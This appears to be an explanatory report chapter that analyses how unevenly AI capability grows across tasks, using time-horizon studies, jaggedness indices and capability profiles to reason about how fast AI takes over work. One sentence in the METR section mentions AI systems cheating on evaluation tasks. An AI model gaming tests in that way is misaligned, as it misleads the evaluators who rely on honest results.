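A technology arrives in a country when the best-placed users adopt it, but it replaces the incumbent only when most other users adopt it too. The threshold model, applied within each country, shows how far apart these two events can be. Suppose advantage is normally distributed across settings, with a standard deviation of 1 in both a rich and a poor country. Average advantage is one unit above the switching cost in the rich country and one unit below it in the poor one. Then 84% of settings in the rich country have switched, and 16% in the poor one. If a technology counts as having arrived once 1% of settings use it, it has arrived in both countries.

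If average advantage grows by 0.25 a year, the technology reaches the poor country eight years after the rich one. If it grows by 1 a year, the delay is only two years, even though the difference in advantage between the countries is the same. Shorter lags between countries are therefore not evidence that the technology has become equally valuable everywhere.

In this model, however, the gap in use is temporary, because the poor country also reaches 84% after the same delay of either eight or two years. The gap lasts only if something else holds adoption back. Advantage might stop growing, as it seems to have done for hybrid corn in western Kansas and Nebraska. Or, as Stokey suggests, some firms in poor countries might adopt modern technology late and others might never adopt it.

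How long the gaps last is uncertain. Comin and Mestieri assume that each country's intensity for a given technology stays constant, and their curves fit reasonably well. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries converge in their use of a typical technology by about 4% a year, which would halve a gap in about 17 years. The two findings are compatible if late countries catch up part of the way and then level off below the leaders.

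Differences in intensity could have large effects on income. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. When Comin and Mestieri put their estimated lags and intensities into a model of economic growth, the model reproduced about three-quarters of this increase. With intensity held at its pre-industrial level, the simulated ratio in 2000 was almost the same as in 1820. The simulation treats 25 technologies as representative of all technologies, but it suggests that a country can receive new technologies promptly and still get much less out of them.

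WIPO reports that the gap in intensity is now narrowing, based on work by Fink and colleagues, who found that it widened for technologies invented before 1990 and narrowed for later ones. The later technologies are 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks, and their intensity is measured by how many people live within range of a network, whether or not they use it. By this measure, developing countries have 110% of the rich countries' intensity for 2G. For cellphones, which are measured by number of users, the average across countries is only about 43% of the rich-country level. The apparent narrowing may therefore show only that companies have built networks widely.

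Generative AI arrived faster still, with users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to WIPO. That shows how quickly people could get access to it, but is weak evidence of how much of their work it had taken over.

National totals also don't show which tasks a technology has taken over. Two countries might have the same number of computers per worker, but in one of them computers might do all the bookkeeping and nothing else, while in the other they do a little of every office job. Comin and Mestieri would assign both countries the same intensity, even though the spread of advantage across tasks could be wide in the first and narrow in the second.

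## How AI success varies with the length of a task

Researchers can test AI on individual tasks, so they don't have to rely on national totals. Two groups have recorded how long various tasks take a person, had AI systems attempt them, and plotted the success rate against that time. The resulting success-duration curve usually slopes down, meaning that AI fails more often on longer tasks. One group found a gentle slope and the other a steep one.

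### Crashing waves and rising tides

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways AI could improve. If AI's success rate drops steeply as tasks get longer, progress comes as a crashing wave. AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding at tasks of a certain length, while much longer tasks stay out of reach. If the success rate drops only slightly as tasks get longer, progress is a rising tide, and success improves a little at every length.

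We would expect a steep curve if long tasks were chains of steps and one mistake ruined the whole task. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 90% of ten-step tasks, 37% of hundred-step tasks and practically no thousand-step tasks. If it improves to 99.9% per step, its success on hundred-step tasks rises from 37% to 90%. The curve is flatter where an AI can notice and repair its mistakes, or where the steps don't depend on one another.

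The table compares two hypothetical AIs that both complete 60% of tasks that take a person 90 minutes. Their slopes are close to those the two groups measured. Each AI then improves until it does as well on any task as it used to on tasks a tenth as long.

| Time the task takes a person | Flat curve, before | Flat curve, after | Steep curve, before | Steep curve, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 minutes | 66% | 72% | 92% | 99% |
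| 1.5 hours | 60% | 66% | 60% | 92% |
| 15 hours | 53% | 60% | 17% | 60% |
| 150 hours | 47% | 53% | 3% | 17% |

Both AIs can now handle tasks ten times as long at the same success rate. Someone whose work consists of 15-hour tasks would hardly notice the change in the first AI, but would see the second go from failing at most of them to succeeding at most of them.

### Sixty thousand ratings by workers

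Mertens and colleagues, at the research group MIT FutureTech, started from the U.S. Department of Labor's list of the tasks that make up each occupation. They kept the 63% of tasks on which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote short, self-contained examples of each task, and 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025 answered them in up to 700 words. The results published in July 2026 cover 6,648 tasks and 60,845 ratings, and replace preliminary figures from April.

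The raters had at least six months' experience in the occupation and didn't know the answers came from AI. They estimated how long the task would take a person and scored each answer from 1 to 9 by how a manager would see it. A 7 means the answer is usable without edits but only just good enough, an 8 means it matches an average worker's, and a 9 means it is better than an average worker's. The models scored at least 7 on 60% of answers, at least 8 on 50%, and 9 on 27%.

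Task length made little difference to AI success. With each tenfold increase in length, the odds of success (the chance of scoring 7 or more divided by the chance of scoring lower) fell by about a quarter, which is a slope of −0.27 in natural log-odds. The fitted success rate falls from about 70% for a five-minute task to 54% for one that takes 24 hours.

The slope differed between job families, as the department calls its broad groups of occupations.

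| Job family | Success rate | Average task length | Change in log-odds per tenfold increase in length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal care and service | 65.5% | 2.9 hours | −0.39 |
| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 21.3 hours | −0.34 |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 20.2 hours | −0.29 |
| Management | 56.0% | 16.8 hours | −0.28 |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% | 3.2 hours | −0.14 |
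| Healthcare practitioners | 64.9% | 3.8 hours | −0.06 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 5.1 hours | +0.06 (not distinguishable from zero) |
| Legal | 49.8% | 10.1 hours | +0.07 (not distinguishable from zero) |

In half of the 22 families, the slope was too small to distinguish from zero, though some of these families had few ratings. The 600 ratings of legal tasks, for example, are consistent with a slope as steep as −0.3.

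For repair work, this table includes only text-based tasks, such as writing up a fault, so the high success rate doesn't mean that language models can fix machines.

Models with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) were better than smaller models mainly at short tasks. Based on the fitted coefficients, they succeeded at about 73% of ten-minute tasks, compared with 63% for smaller models, and at 55% of 40-hour tasks, compared with 50%. Models released in 2025 beat older ones by about eight percentage points on ten-minute tasks and nine on 40-hour tasks, so progress over time has not been confined to short tasks.

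Mertens and colleagues project that if the trend continues, the leading models will succeed at 88 to 97% of these tasks by 2030, depending on task length. They project 85 to 96% for work as good as an average worker's, and 78 to 91% for work that is better. They expect near-perfect success to take until about 2035.

### A fast-growing horizon and a slow rise in success

Mertens and colleagues report that between the second quarter of 2024 and the third quarter of 2025, the leading models went from about 60% to 70% success on tasks that take a person an hour and a half. That gain sounds modest, but the same improvement sounds extremely fast when measured by the length of task the models could do at a given success rate, which doubled every 2.7 months.

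A success rate of 60% means odds of 1.5 to 1, or log-odds of 0.41. A success rate of 70% means log-odds of 0.85, so the models gained 0.44 in 15 months. Log-odds fall by only 0.27 when tasks are ten times as long, so a gain of 0.44 offsets a 43-fold increase in length, from an hour and a half to about 65 hours. That is 5.4 doublings in 15 months, or one every 2.8 months. The small difference from 2.7 months comes from rounding and a slightly different fitted slope for the leading models.

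Raising the success rate from 10% to 90% requires the log-odds to rise by 4.39. At a rate of 0.44 every 15 months, this would take more than 12 years. If task length doubled every 2.8 months, it would double more than 50 times in that period, and the resulting length would be meaningless.

If the slope were instead 0.6 per doubling of length, which is typical of the steep curves, going from 10% to 90% success would take only 7.3 doublings, or 20 months instead of 12.4 years at the same 2.8 months per doubling. A doubling time alone is therefore not enough to work out how quickly AI goes from failing at a kind of task to doing it reliably. Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by the change in success rates for this reason.

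### METR's steeper curves

The steep curves come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. An AI then attempts each task six times, a program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the AI cheated. METR fits a logistic curve relating the AI's success to task length, and the horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

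A task's length here is the time it takes people who are about as familiar with it as a new hire would be. Someone who already knows the project might finish a "two-hour" task much sooner.

In METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), the average slope on these tasks is about 0.6 per doubling of length, or 2.0 per tenfold increase, more than seven times as steep as the slope Mertens and colleagues found. At that slope, an AI with a one-hour horizon would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour ones. When Mertens and colleagues fitted their own equation to METR's data, the slope was only 1.08 per tenfold increase, probably because they fitted one curve to models of very different ability, and such a curve is flatter than the curve for any single model.

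METR originally found that horizons had doubled every seven months since 2019, and perhaps every four months in 2024. By January 2026, METR (2026) had few tasks left that the latest models couldn't do, and in May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

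The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data allowing for failed human attempts and uncertain task lengths, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were systematically slower or faster than typical professionals, but at the current pace that is only about four months of progress. A more basic problem is that, according to *How to game the METR plot*, only 14 tasks were between one and four hours long, the range that the leading models passed through in 2025.

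Some doublings of the horizon also take more improvement than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI, using the results of 26 models. Difficulty rose steadily with length over most of the range, but hardly at all between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute horizon therefore took much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nobody knows whether difficulty levels off again beyond the longest tasks METR has tested. If it does, horizons could jump from weeks to years after a modest improvement. If it rises more steeply instead, they could stall while AI keeps improving.

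The next table compares the two sets of results. Its last row gives the delay between AI reaching a given success rate on half-hour tasks and reaching the same rate on 25-hour tasks. Four-fifths of the ratings that Mertens and colleagues collected are for tasks in that range.

| | Mertens and colleagues | METR |
|---|---|---|
| Log-odds lost per doubling of length | 0.08 | 0.6 |
| Time for the horizon to double | 2.8 months | 3.6 months |
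| Log-odds gained per year | 0.35 | 2.0 |
| Time from 10% to 90% success at one length | 12.4 years | 2.2 years |
| Delay between half-hour and 25-hour tasks | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes METR's models as "jumping from succeeding almost never to almost always in just a few years", which fits the 2.2 years in the table. The flatter slope of −1.08 would give about four years instead.

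Long tasks come less than two years after short ones in both columns, which is too short a delay to make a takeoff gradual. The columns differ because AI's log-odds of success rose almost six times as fast on METR's tasks, so the disagreement about takeoff is about how fast AI improves at tasks of a given length.

The two groups measured different periods as well as different work. The 3.6-month doubling time is based partly on models from 2026, while the MIT study stops at August 2025. Mertens and colleagues call their 2030 projection an upper bound, because growth in computing power may slow. But the projection assumes a constant pace of progress, and METR's horizons now double about twice as fast as on average between 2019 and early 2025. If AI's progress on text-based office work has sped up similarly, the projected date of 2030 is too late.

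### Horizons in different kinds of work

METR's domain comparison used published results from nine sets of tests and data on Tesla's driving software. In early 2025, horizons in programming, mathematics contests and science questions were mostly between 50 and 200 minutes and doubled every two to six months. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter on tests where the AI operated a computer by looking at the screen and clicking.

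A factor of 40 to 100 is between 5.3 and 6.6 doublings. At four months per doubling, an AI would need only about two years to get from the shorter horizon to the longer one, so METR describes computer use as about two years behind. Tesla's driving software improved much more slowly, by about 0.6 doublings a year, and at that rate a 100-fold improvement would take 11 years. Differences in speed matter even more than the present gap, because a field that improves more slowly falls further behind.

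METR expects that horizons across all economically valuable tasks range over several orders of magnitude. Suppose their standard deviation (s) is one order of magnitude and they all double every four months, which is a growth rate (v) of about 0.9 orders of magnitude per year. AI would then take 2.56 · s / v, or 2.8 years, to go from reaching a given horizon in a tenth of fields to reaching it in nine-tenths. With a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, it would take 5.7 years.

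These tests probably understate the spread. Researchers build them where answers are easy to score, and developers can train models most easily on the same kind of work. None of the tests covers much of what managers or nurses do. METR's latest update included some tasks that take judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of these, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing a test doesn't obviously take a person longer than the week-long programming tasks that the same generation of models can finish, so length is probably not what makes it hard.

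AI also seems to handle shorter tasks in AI companies' own work than test results would suggest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. If the companies' horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would be about a year and a half behind the extrapolation. Naam finds that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than that between June and October, so the lag is getting longer. This matters for forecasters who use time horizons to predict when AI will automate AI research.

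### Does a flat curve mean a wide spread?

The flat curve is weak evidence that AI's advantage is very uneven across office tasks, and so that takeoff there will be gradual, because the unevenness it implies is implausibly large. In the threshold model, a task switches to AI once the AI's horizon exceeds the task's threshold, so a flat curve means that thresholds vary a lot among tasks of the same length. Dividing 1.81 by the slope gives the standard deviation of these thresholds, which is three doublings (a factor of eight) for METR's tasks and 22 doublings (a factor of about five million) for the tasks in the MIT study. With a spread of 22 doublings, about one in seven one-hour tasks would have to be as hard for AI as a typical task that takes a person more than 500 years.

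It is more sensible to conclude that length is a poor guide to how hard these tasks are for AI than to take that number literally. In the MIT data, length explains about half a percent of the variation in success, by a standard measure of fit. METR treats time horizons as meaningless when the slope is below 0.25 per doubling of task length, and the MIT slope is a third of that. Even the job family with the steepest slope, at 0.12, is below that threshold.

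METR had the same problem with questions about videos. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would give a horizon of over 1,000 minutes, but a longer video doesn't necessarily take more steps to understand. Epoch AI, a research group, points out that when AI could quickly find facts in texts that would take people days to read, the best systems still failed more than half of a set of computer tasks that take people about two minutes.

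Shuffling the recorded lengths among the tasks in the MIT study would flatten the curve and make the calculated horizon double almost instantly, without changing any AI or making any task easier. The 12.4-year figure would stay the same, because it is calculated only from the rise in success over time. So any good evidence for a gradual takeoff has to come from how slowly success rises, not from the slope of the curve.

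That rise may be faster than measured, because raters make mistakes. Suppose they accept 30% of inadequate answers and reject 20% of adequate ones. A true success rate of 60% would then be measured as 60%, but a true rate of 80% would be measured as only 70%. The true rise would be 20 percentage points instead of the measured 10, and the time for the success rate to rise from 10% to 90% would fall from 12.4 years to 5.6. The true slope would be about twice as steep as the measured one, but still much flatter than METR's.

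The MIT data contain some sign of this. Mertens and colleagues excluded anyone who failed more than one of four attention checks, and about 40% of the remaining ratings came from people who had failed one. In their ratings, success rose by 0.34 log-odds a year, compared with 0.41 among those who passed every check. Less careful raters apparently saw less progress, but the slope with respect to task length was the same in both groups, so carelessness of this kind doesn't explain why the curve is so flat.

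Raters could also have misjudged how long the tasks take, since nobody timed them. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the raters' estimates would have to be off by a typical factor of 5.5 to flatten METR's pooled slope from −1.08 to −0.27, and they consider errors that large implausible. They may be right if the lengths are the only source of error, but their calculation leaves out mistakes in the scores, and the two kinds of error would add up.

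The way the researchers prepared the tasks probably flattened the curve too. GPT-5 had to describe each example in about 150 words and include everything needed to solve it. Someone who spends a week on a report may spend most of that week finding documents, asking colleagues and correcting early mistakes. If the prompt supplies the results of that work, only a short writing task remains, but it is still counted as a week's work. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge that they had to exclude work with files, software and other people. But they point out that the 700-word limit should have hurt long tasks most and made the curve steeper.

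Screening has the opposite effect on the spread. The researchers removed much of the work that AI does worst when they dropped tasks on which GPT-4 predicted little time savings. The success rates of the best and worst job families differ by 0.81 log-odds, or only a little over two years of progress at the measured pace. The differences are surely larger across all work, including physical work.

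The measured pace also may not have held for long. Extrapolating it backwards implies that the leading models had a 10% success rate around the beginning of 2017, when no language model could have done close to a tenth of these tasks. The success rate must have risen much faster at first than the 12.4-year figure implies, perhaps because progress came in bursts or because lenient raters would have accepted some answers from any fluent model.

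Even an accurate success rate of 60%, like a 50% time horizon, doesn't show whether AI does some tasks reliably or all of them unreliably. The MIT study can't distinguish these possibilities because it didn't test how often the same model succeeds on repeated attempts at the same task. In *How will AI automation hit*, Mertens told Murray that the success rates don't show what share of tasks employers can or should automate today.

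A 60% success rate could mean that AI reliably does 60% of the tasks or that it has a 60% chance at every task. In the first case, employers can hand over those tasks now and about eight percentage points more each year, so the change is gradual. In the second, an employer who needs 95% reliability can't hand over any of them yet. At the measured pace, AI would reach 95% on 90-minute tasks in about the middle of 2031, and it would reach that level on half-hour and 25-hour tasks within 1.3 years of each other. A slow, even rise in success would then abruptly change who does the work. In METR's repeated attempts at tasks of about two hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at roughly a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest, which suggests that real systems fall somewhere between the two cases.

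## Jaggedness scores and capability profiles

Time horizons sort tasks by how long they take people, so they give little information about tasks that are quick for people but hard for AI. Another way to measure unevenness is to test AI on many abilities and see how much its performance relative to humans varies across them.

### Measuring in human standard deviations

Morris, Altman and colleagues of Google DeepMind proposed such a measure in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026). For each task they calculate

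z = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

A z of 1 means that the model does better than about 84% of people, if human scores follow a bell curve. Extreme z-scores are clipped at some limit. If the limit is 3, for instance, anything above 3 counts as 3 and anything below −3 counts as −3. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores across tasks. A model that is equally far ahead of people on every task, or equally far behind, has a J of 0.

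They illustrate the method with two of Google's models and two benchmarks.

| | AIME 2025 (contest mathematics) | ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Human average | 6.24 out of 15 | 64.2% |
| Human standard deviation | 3.5 | 22.8 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 (z = 1.99) | 41% (z = −1.02) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 (z = 2.29) | 75% (z = 0.47) |

With only two tasks, J is half the difference between the z-scores, which makes it 1.50 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.91 for Gemini 3 Pro. The average z-score rose from 0.49 to 1.38.

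In one model generation, average advantage grew by 0.89 (v), about as much as the remaining spread of 0.91 (s). The formula 2.56 · s / v then gives 2.6 generations for AI to go from outperforming the average person on 10% of tasks to outperforming them on 90%. Google released the two models about eight months apart, so this would take a little under two years, or nearly three with the older model's spread of 1.50. Either would be an abrupt takeoff.

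Morris and colleagues suggest that very jagged systems will tend to complement workers, who keep an advantage where the AI is weak. Smoother systems might have little effect on jobs until AI becomes the better value, and then replace workers quickly and wholesale. The threshold model predicts the same for a small spread, but they offer it as a hypothesis and don't consider speed. They also point out that a jagged system could cause a fast takeoff if its strengths were in coding and AI research.

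### Ceilings, clipping and the choice of tests

Morris and colleagues use the two benchmarks only to illustrate the calculation, and a different pair would give a very different answer. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on visual tasks such as counting tangled loops. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, got 10.6% right. Three human participants averaged 96.1%, and their scores were so close together that GPT-5.5 was roughly 50 human standard deviations below their average. A model with that result and Gemini 3 Pro's mathematics result would have a J of about 2.6 with clipping and about 25 without it.

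The two benchmarks in the example also compare the models with different groups of people. The AIME is an invitational contest for strong high-school students, while the average for the visual puzzles comes from a much less selected group. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would surely reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, and J would be 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one.

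J was also likely to fall whatever Google did, because both tests have a maximum score. A perfect score gives a z of 2.50 on the AIME and 1.57 on the puzzles, so Gemini 2.5 Pro could gain at most 0.51 on the AIME but 2.59 on the puzzles. Any model that answers every question on both tests correctly has a J of 0.47, even if it is far better at one kind of problem than the other.

Clipping has a similar effect. Suppose AI is always four human standard deviations better at one task than at another, and gains one standard deviation a year at both.

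| Year | z on the stronger task | z on the weaker task | Standard deviation without clipping | J with clipping at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | −7 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | −4 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

J rises and then falls, although the unevenness never changes. AI overtakes the average person at the stronger task in year 3 and at the weaker one in year 7. Someone who saw J begin to fall after year 5 might wrongly conclude that the weaker ability was catching up.

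### A ten-part profile

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as AI that matches the range and skill of a well-educated adult. They take their list of ten abilities from a leading theory of human intelligence, and each ability is worth ten points.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
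| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues had not added a newer model to the project's page.

The average rose by 3.0 points per ability, while the standard deviation across abilities grew slightly, from 2.7 to 3.1, whereas Google's example became less uneven. The spread is again about as large as the gain from one model to the next, but this gain took almost two and a half years, so the same formula gives about six and a half years instead of two.

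That figure is no more reliable than the earlier one. The formula assumes that every ability improves at the same speed, but three of the ten didn't improve. The score also gives no extra points for exceeding the level of an educated adult, which hides how far ahead AI is in some areas. Hendrycks and colleagues weight all ten abilities equally and leave out physical skills, and they warn that the score doesn't directly predict automation.

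The ten abilities aren't independent either. Khoja and Hiscott (2025) argue in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* that poor vision also lowers models' scores for reasoning, working memory and speed. On a visual IQ test, for example, leading models scored 15 to 40 points higher when given text descriptions of the puzzles instead of pictures. If Khoja and Hiscott are right, better vision would raise several scores at once, and the weaknesses would disappear more abruptly than a list of ten separate abilities suggests.

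### Simple questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for weaknesses in newer models using questions that most people find easy. One asks how many of the mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The exam has 136 groups of four similar questions. Each group started from a question that at least one model had failed and at least three out of four people had solved.

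Eighteen models each answered every question six times. These answers were used to calculate how often a model is correct on a single try, and how often it would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers out of 16.

| Model | Single try | 16 out of 16, all groups | 16 out of 16, mathematics and rule-following | 16 out of 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
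| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 83.3% | 62.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 75.2% | 51.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% | 46.5% | 4.1% |

Sixteen out of 16 is a demanding standard. People answered the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time, and twelve of the models scored higher than that on a single try. If people's mistakes were independent, a person would get 16 out of 16 only about 21% of the time. Kelly and colleagues didn't ask any person the same question repeatedly, so their results can't show whether the best models are less consistent than people.

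GPT-6.2 Astra answers nearly every question correctly every time and fails a few nearly every time. It scores 97.8% on a single try and gets 16 out of 16 tries right 92.4% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, the second figure would be only 70%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the weaker model, often gets a question right on one try and wrong on the next. Much of its unevenness is therefore between tries, while Astra's remaining unevenness is between tasks, which is the kind that could make takeoff gradual.

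Mistakes about what is in an image made up 73% of the wrong answers. People showed the opposite pattern, doing best on visual questions and worst on mathematics and logic. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and AI accuracy was −0.64. More reasoning effort hardly helped with images. When Kelly and colleagues reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, its 16-out-of-16 score fell by 42 points in mathematics and rule-following but only 3 in vision.

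Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models fail, so the exam is better evidence of where AI is weak than of how often it fails in ordinary use. The visual weakness is also shrinking quickly. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released around the start of September 2026, scored 73.9% on the visual groups by the stricter standard, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 90.2% less than three months later.

### Why correlated scores don't mean a small spread

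Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) compared 96 configurations of recent models on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, coding and professional work, counting the same model at different reasoning settings separately. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and a single dimension accounted for 79% of the variation in scores. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts that share at 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks. In tests of people, a single dimension typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation, according to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026).

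This might suggest that AI has one general ability, and so that it will overtake people at everything together. But correlations compare models with one another and leave human performance out of the calculation. In the following invented example, three successive models have these z-scores relative to people:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| Vision | −3 | −2 | −1 |
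| Planning | −3.0 | −2.9 | −2.8 |

All three abilities are perfectly correlated, so a single dimension accounts for all of the variation. Yet every model is four standard deviations better at mathematics than at vision. At this pace, vision reaches the human average one model later, and planning takes another 28 models. A strong common factor therefore doesn't show that AI's advantage is similar across tasks, or even that it is growing at a similar speed across them.

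Some of the correlation exists only because newer models are better at most things. In Zhu's data, release date explains about half of the variation in the common factor. Removing the date trend lowered that factor's share of the variation shared across benchmarks from 74.5% to about 60%. This is still large, so models of the same age also differ in overall ability. But *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) points out that a statistical factor describes an association between scores and doesn't identify a mechanism inside the models.

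The choice of benchmarks also matters. Zhu left out the only benchmark that used images because too few models had taken it, but Kelly and colleagues found most of the mistakes on tasks with images. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) finds that a single number per model predicts most scores well, but cites an analysis that found a second dimension. Models high on this dimension were good at coding and poor at vision and mathematics, a combination common among Anthropic's Claude models.

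The common factor may also be getting weaker. Krakauer finds that it accounted for 92% of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% once models trained to reason at length appeared. The first figure comes from eight models and the second from four, so the change could easily be due to chance.

### Will the gaps fill?

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from October 2025, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner gives several reasons to expect AI to stay uneven. One is that developers can train a model intensively on tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, but nobody can quickly check whether a business strategy or a plan for several children's summer camps will work.

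AI also needs information about the job. A programmer can give a model the whole codebase as text, but a colleague of Toner's who manages grants at Georgetown University has to deal with awkward web portals, outdated guidance and the particular people who can approve an exception. Toner doubts that a system built for that office would work in another.

Some users of AI, such as armies and companies that serve the public, face people who try to make it fail. Scientists using AI in their own laboratory rarely have this problem. Finally, much work is physical, including parts of jobs that seem to be done at a desk. An event planner may need to walk through the venue, and an experienced chemist advising a colleague by video call draws on decades of building and repairing equipment.

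Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because models still miscount objects in pictures, which is easy to check. The need for local information has a precedent in hybrid corn, which breeders had to develop separately for each area. Physical work probably adds the most to the spread, and neither the ten-part score nor Humanity's First Exam covers it.

Toner thinks AI may eventually outdo people at most or all things and be very disruptive in the meantime, and she does not conclude that change will be slow. She allows that people who expect jaggedness to disappear could be right. Some of them expect "drop-in remote workers", AI systems that can do everything a remote employee does, so companies would not need to reorganize. Others expect AI to automate AI research and use that research to fix its own weaknesses.

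Khoja and Hiscott think ordinary engineering will close most of the gaps in the ten-part score. For example, OpenAI's models improved from 43.8% to 70.8% on part of a spatial reasoning test between May 2024 and August 2025, compared with a human average of 88.9%. The exception is long-term memory storage, since a model doesn't keep learning after training. Khoja and Hiscott expect closing this gap to take a breakthrough about as large as the one that produced the first reasoning models. Khoja gives a 50% chance that some company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

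Models overcame one deep weakness within months. ARC-AGI-3 tests them on unfamiliar games without instructions. In spring 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that by September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. So part of the remaining weakness was in the software around the model.

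Someone who waits for AI's worst ability to reach human level will be late in noticing how capable AI has become. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) argues this with a model of production in which a job succeeds only if every task in it does. Suppose a job has five tasks and a person does each one correctly 90% of the time. An AI does four of them correctly 99% of the time but the fifth only 30% of the time.

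| Who does the work | Chance that the whole job succeeds |
|---|---|
| Person alone | 59% |
| AI alone | 29% |
| AI does four tasks, person does the fifth | 86% |

If the employer can divide the job, the person keeps the fifth task until AI does it correctly 90% of the time. If the employer has to give the whole job to one or the other, AI becomes the better choice once it does the fifth task correctly about 62% of the time, because its strength at the other four makes up for its weakness at the fifth. An employer who can't divide jobs therefore starts using AI later but may replace people completely sooner.

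Coey expects employers to redesign jobs to use AI for the tasks it does well. This works only if employers or the AI can identify those tasks.

### Is the human range narrow?

A separate argument for abrupt takeoff starts from Yudkowsky's claim that the distance from the "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny on the scale of possible minds. If so, AI might spend a long time below human level and then quickly pass almost everyone.

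AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects evidence against this. Chess programs took about forty years to rise from an Elo rating of 1300 (a fairly weak player) to 2800 (a world champion). On the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, AI took only two or three years to go from matching the weaker champions to beating the best, but AI Impacts guess that going from beginner to champion would have taken at least a decade. They also cite a 1957 study in which the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive.

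Supporters of the narrow-range view point out that human brains are built almost identically. AI Impacts replies that runners' bodies are too, yet the fastest can run a mile about four times as fast as a mediocre runner. But it doesn't think large differences between people prove that AI will cross the human range slowly. Harmful mutations could cause large differences in ability, just as removing a random part can make a machine much worse. That tells us little about how hard it would be to build a better machine. Most of AI Impacts' examples of AI progress also come from board games.

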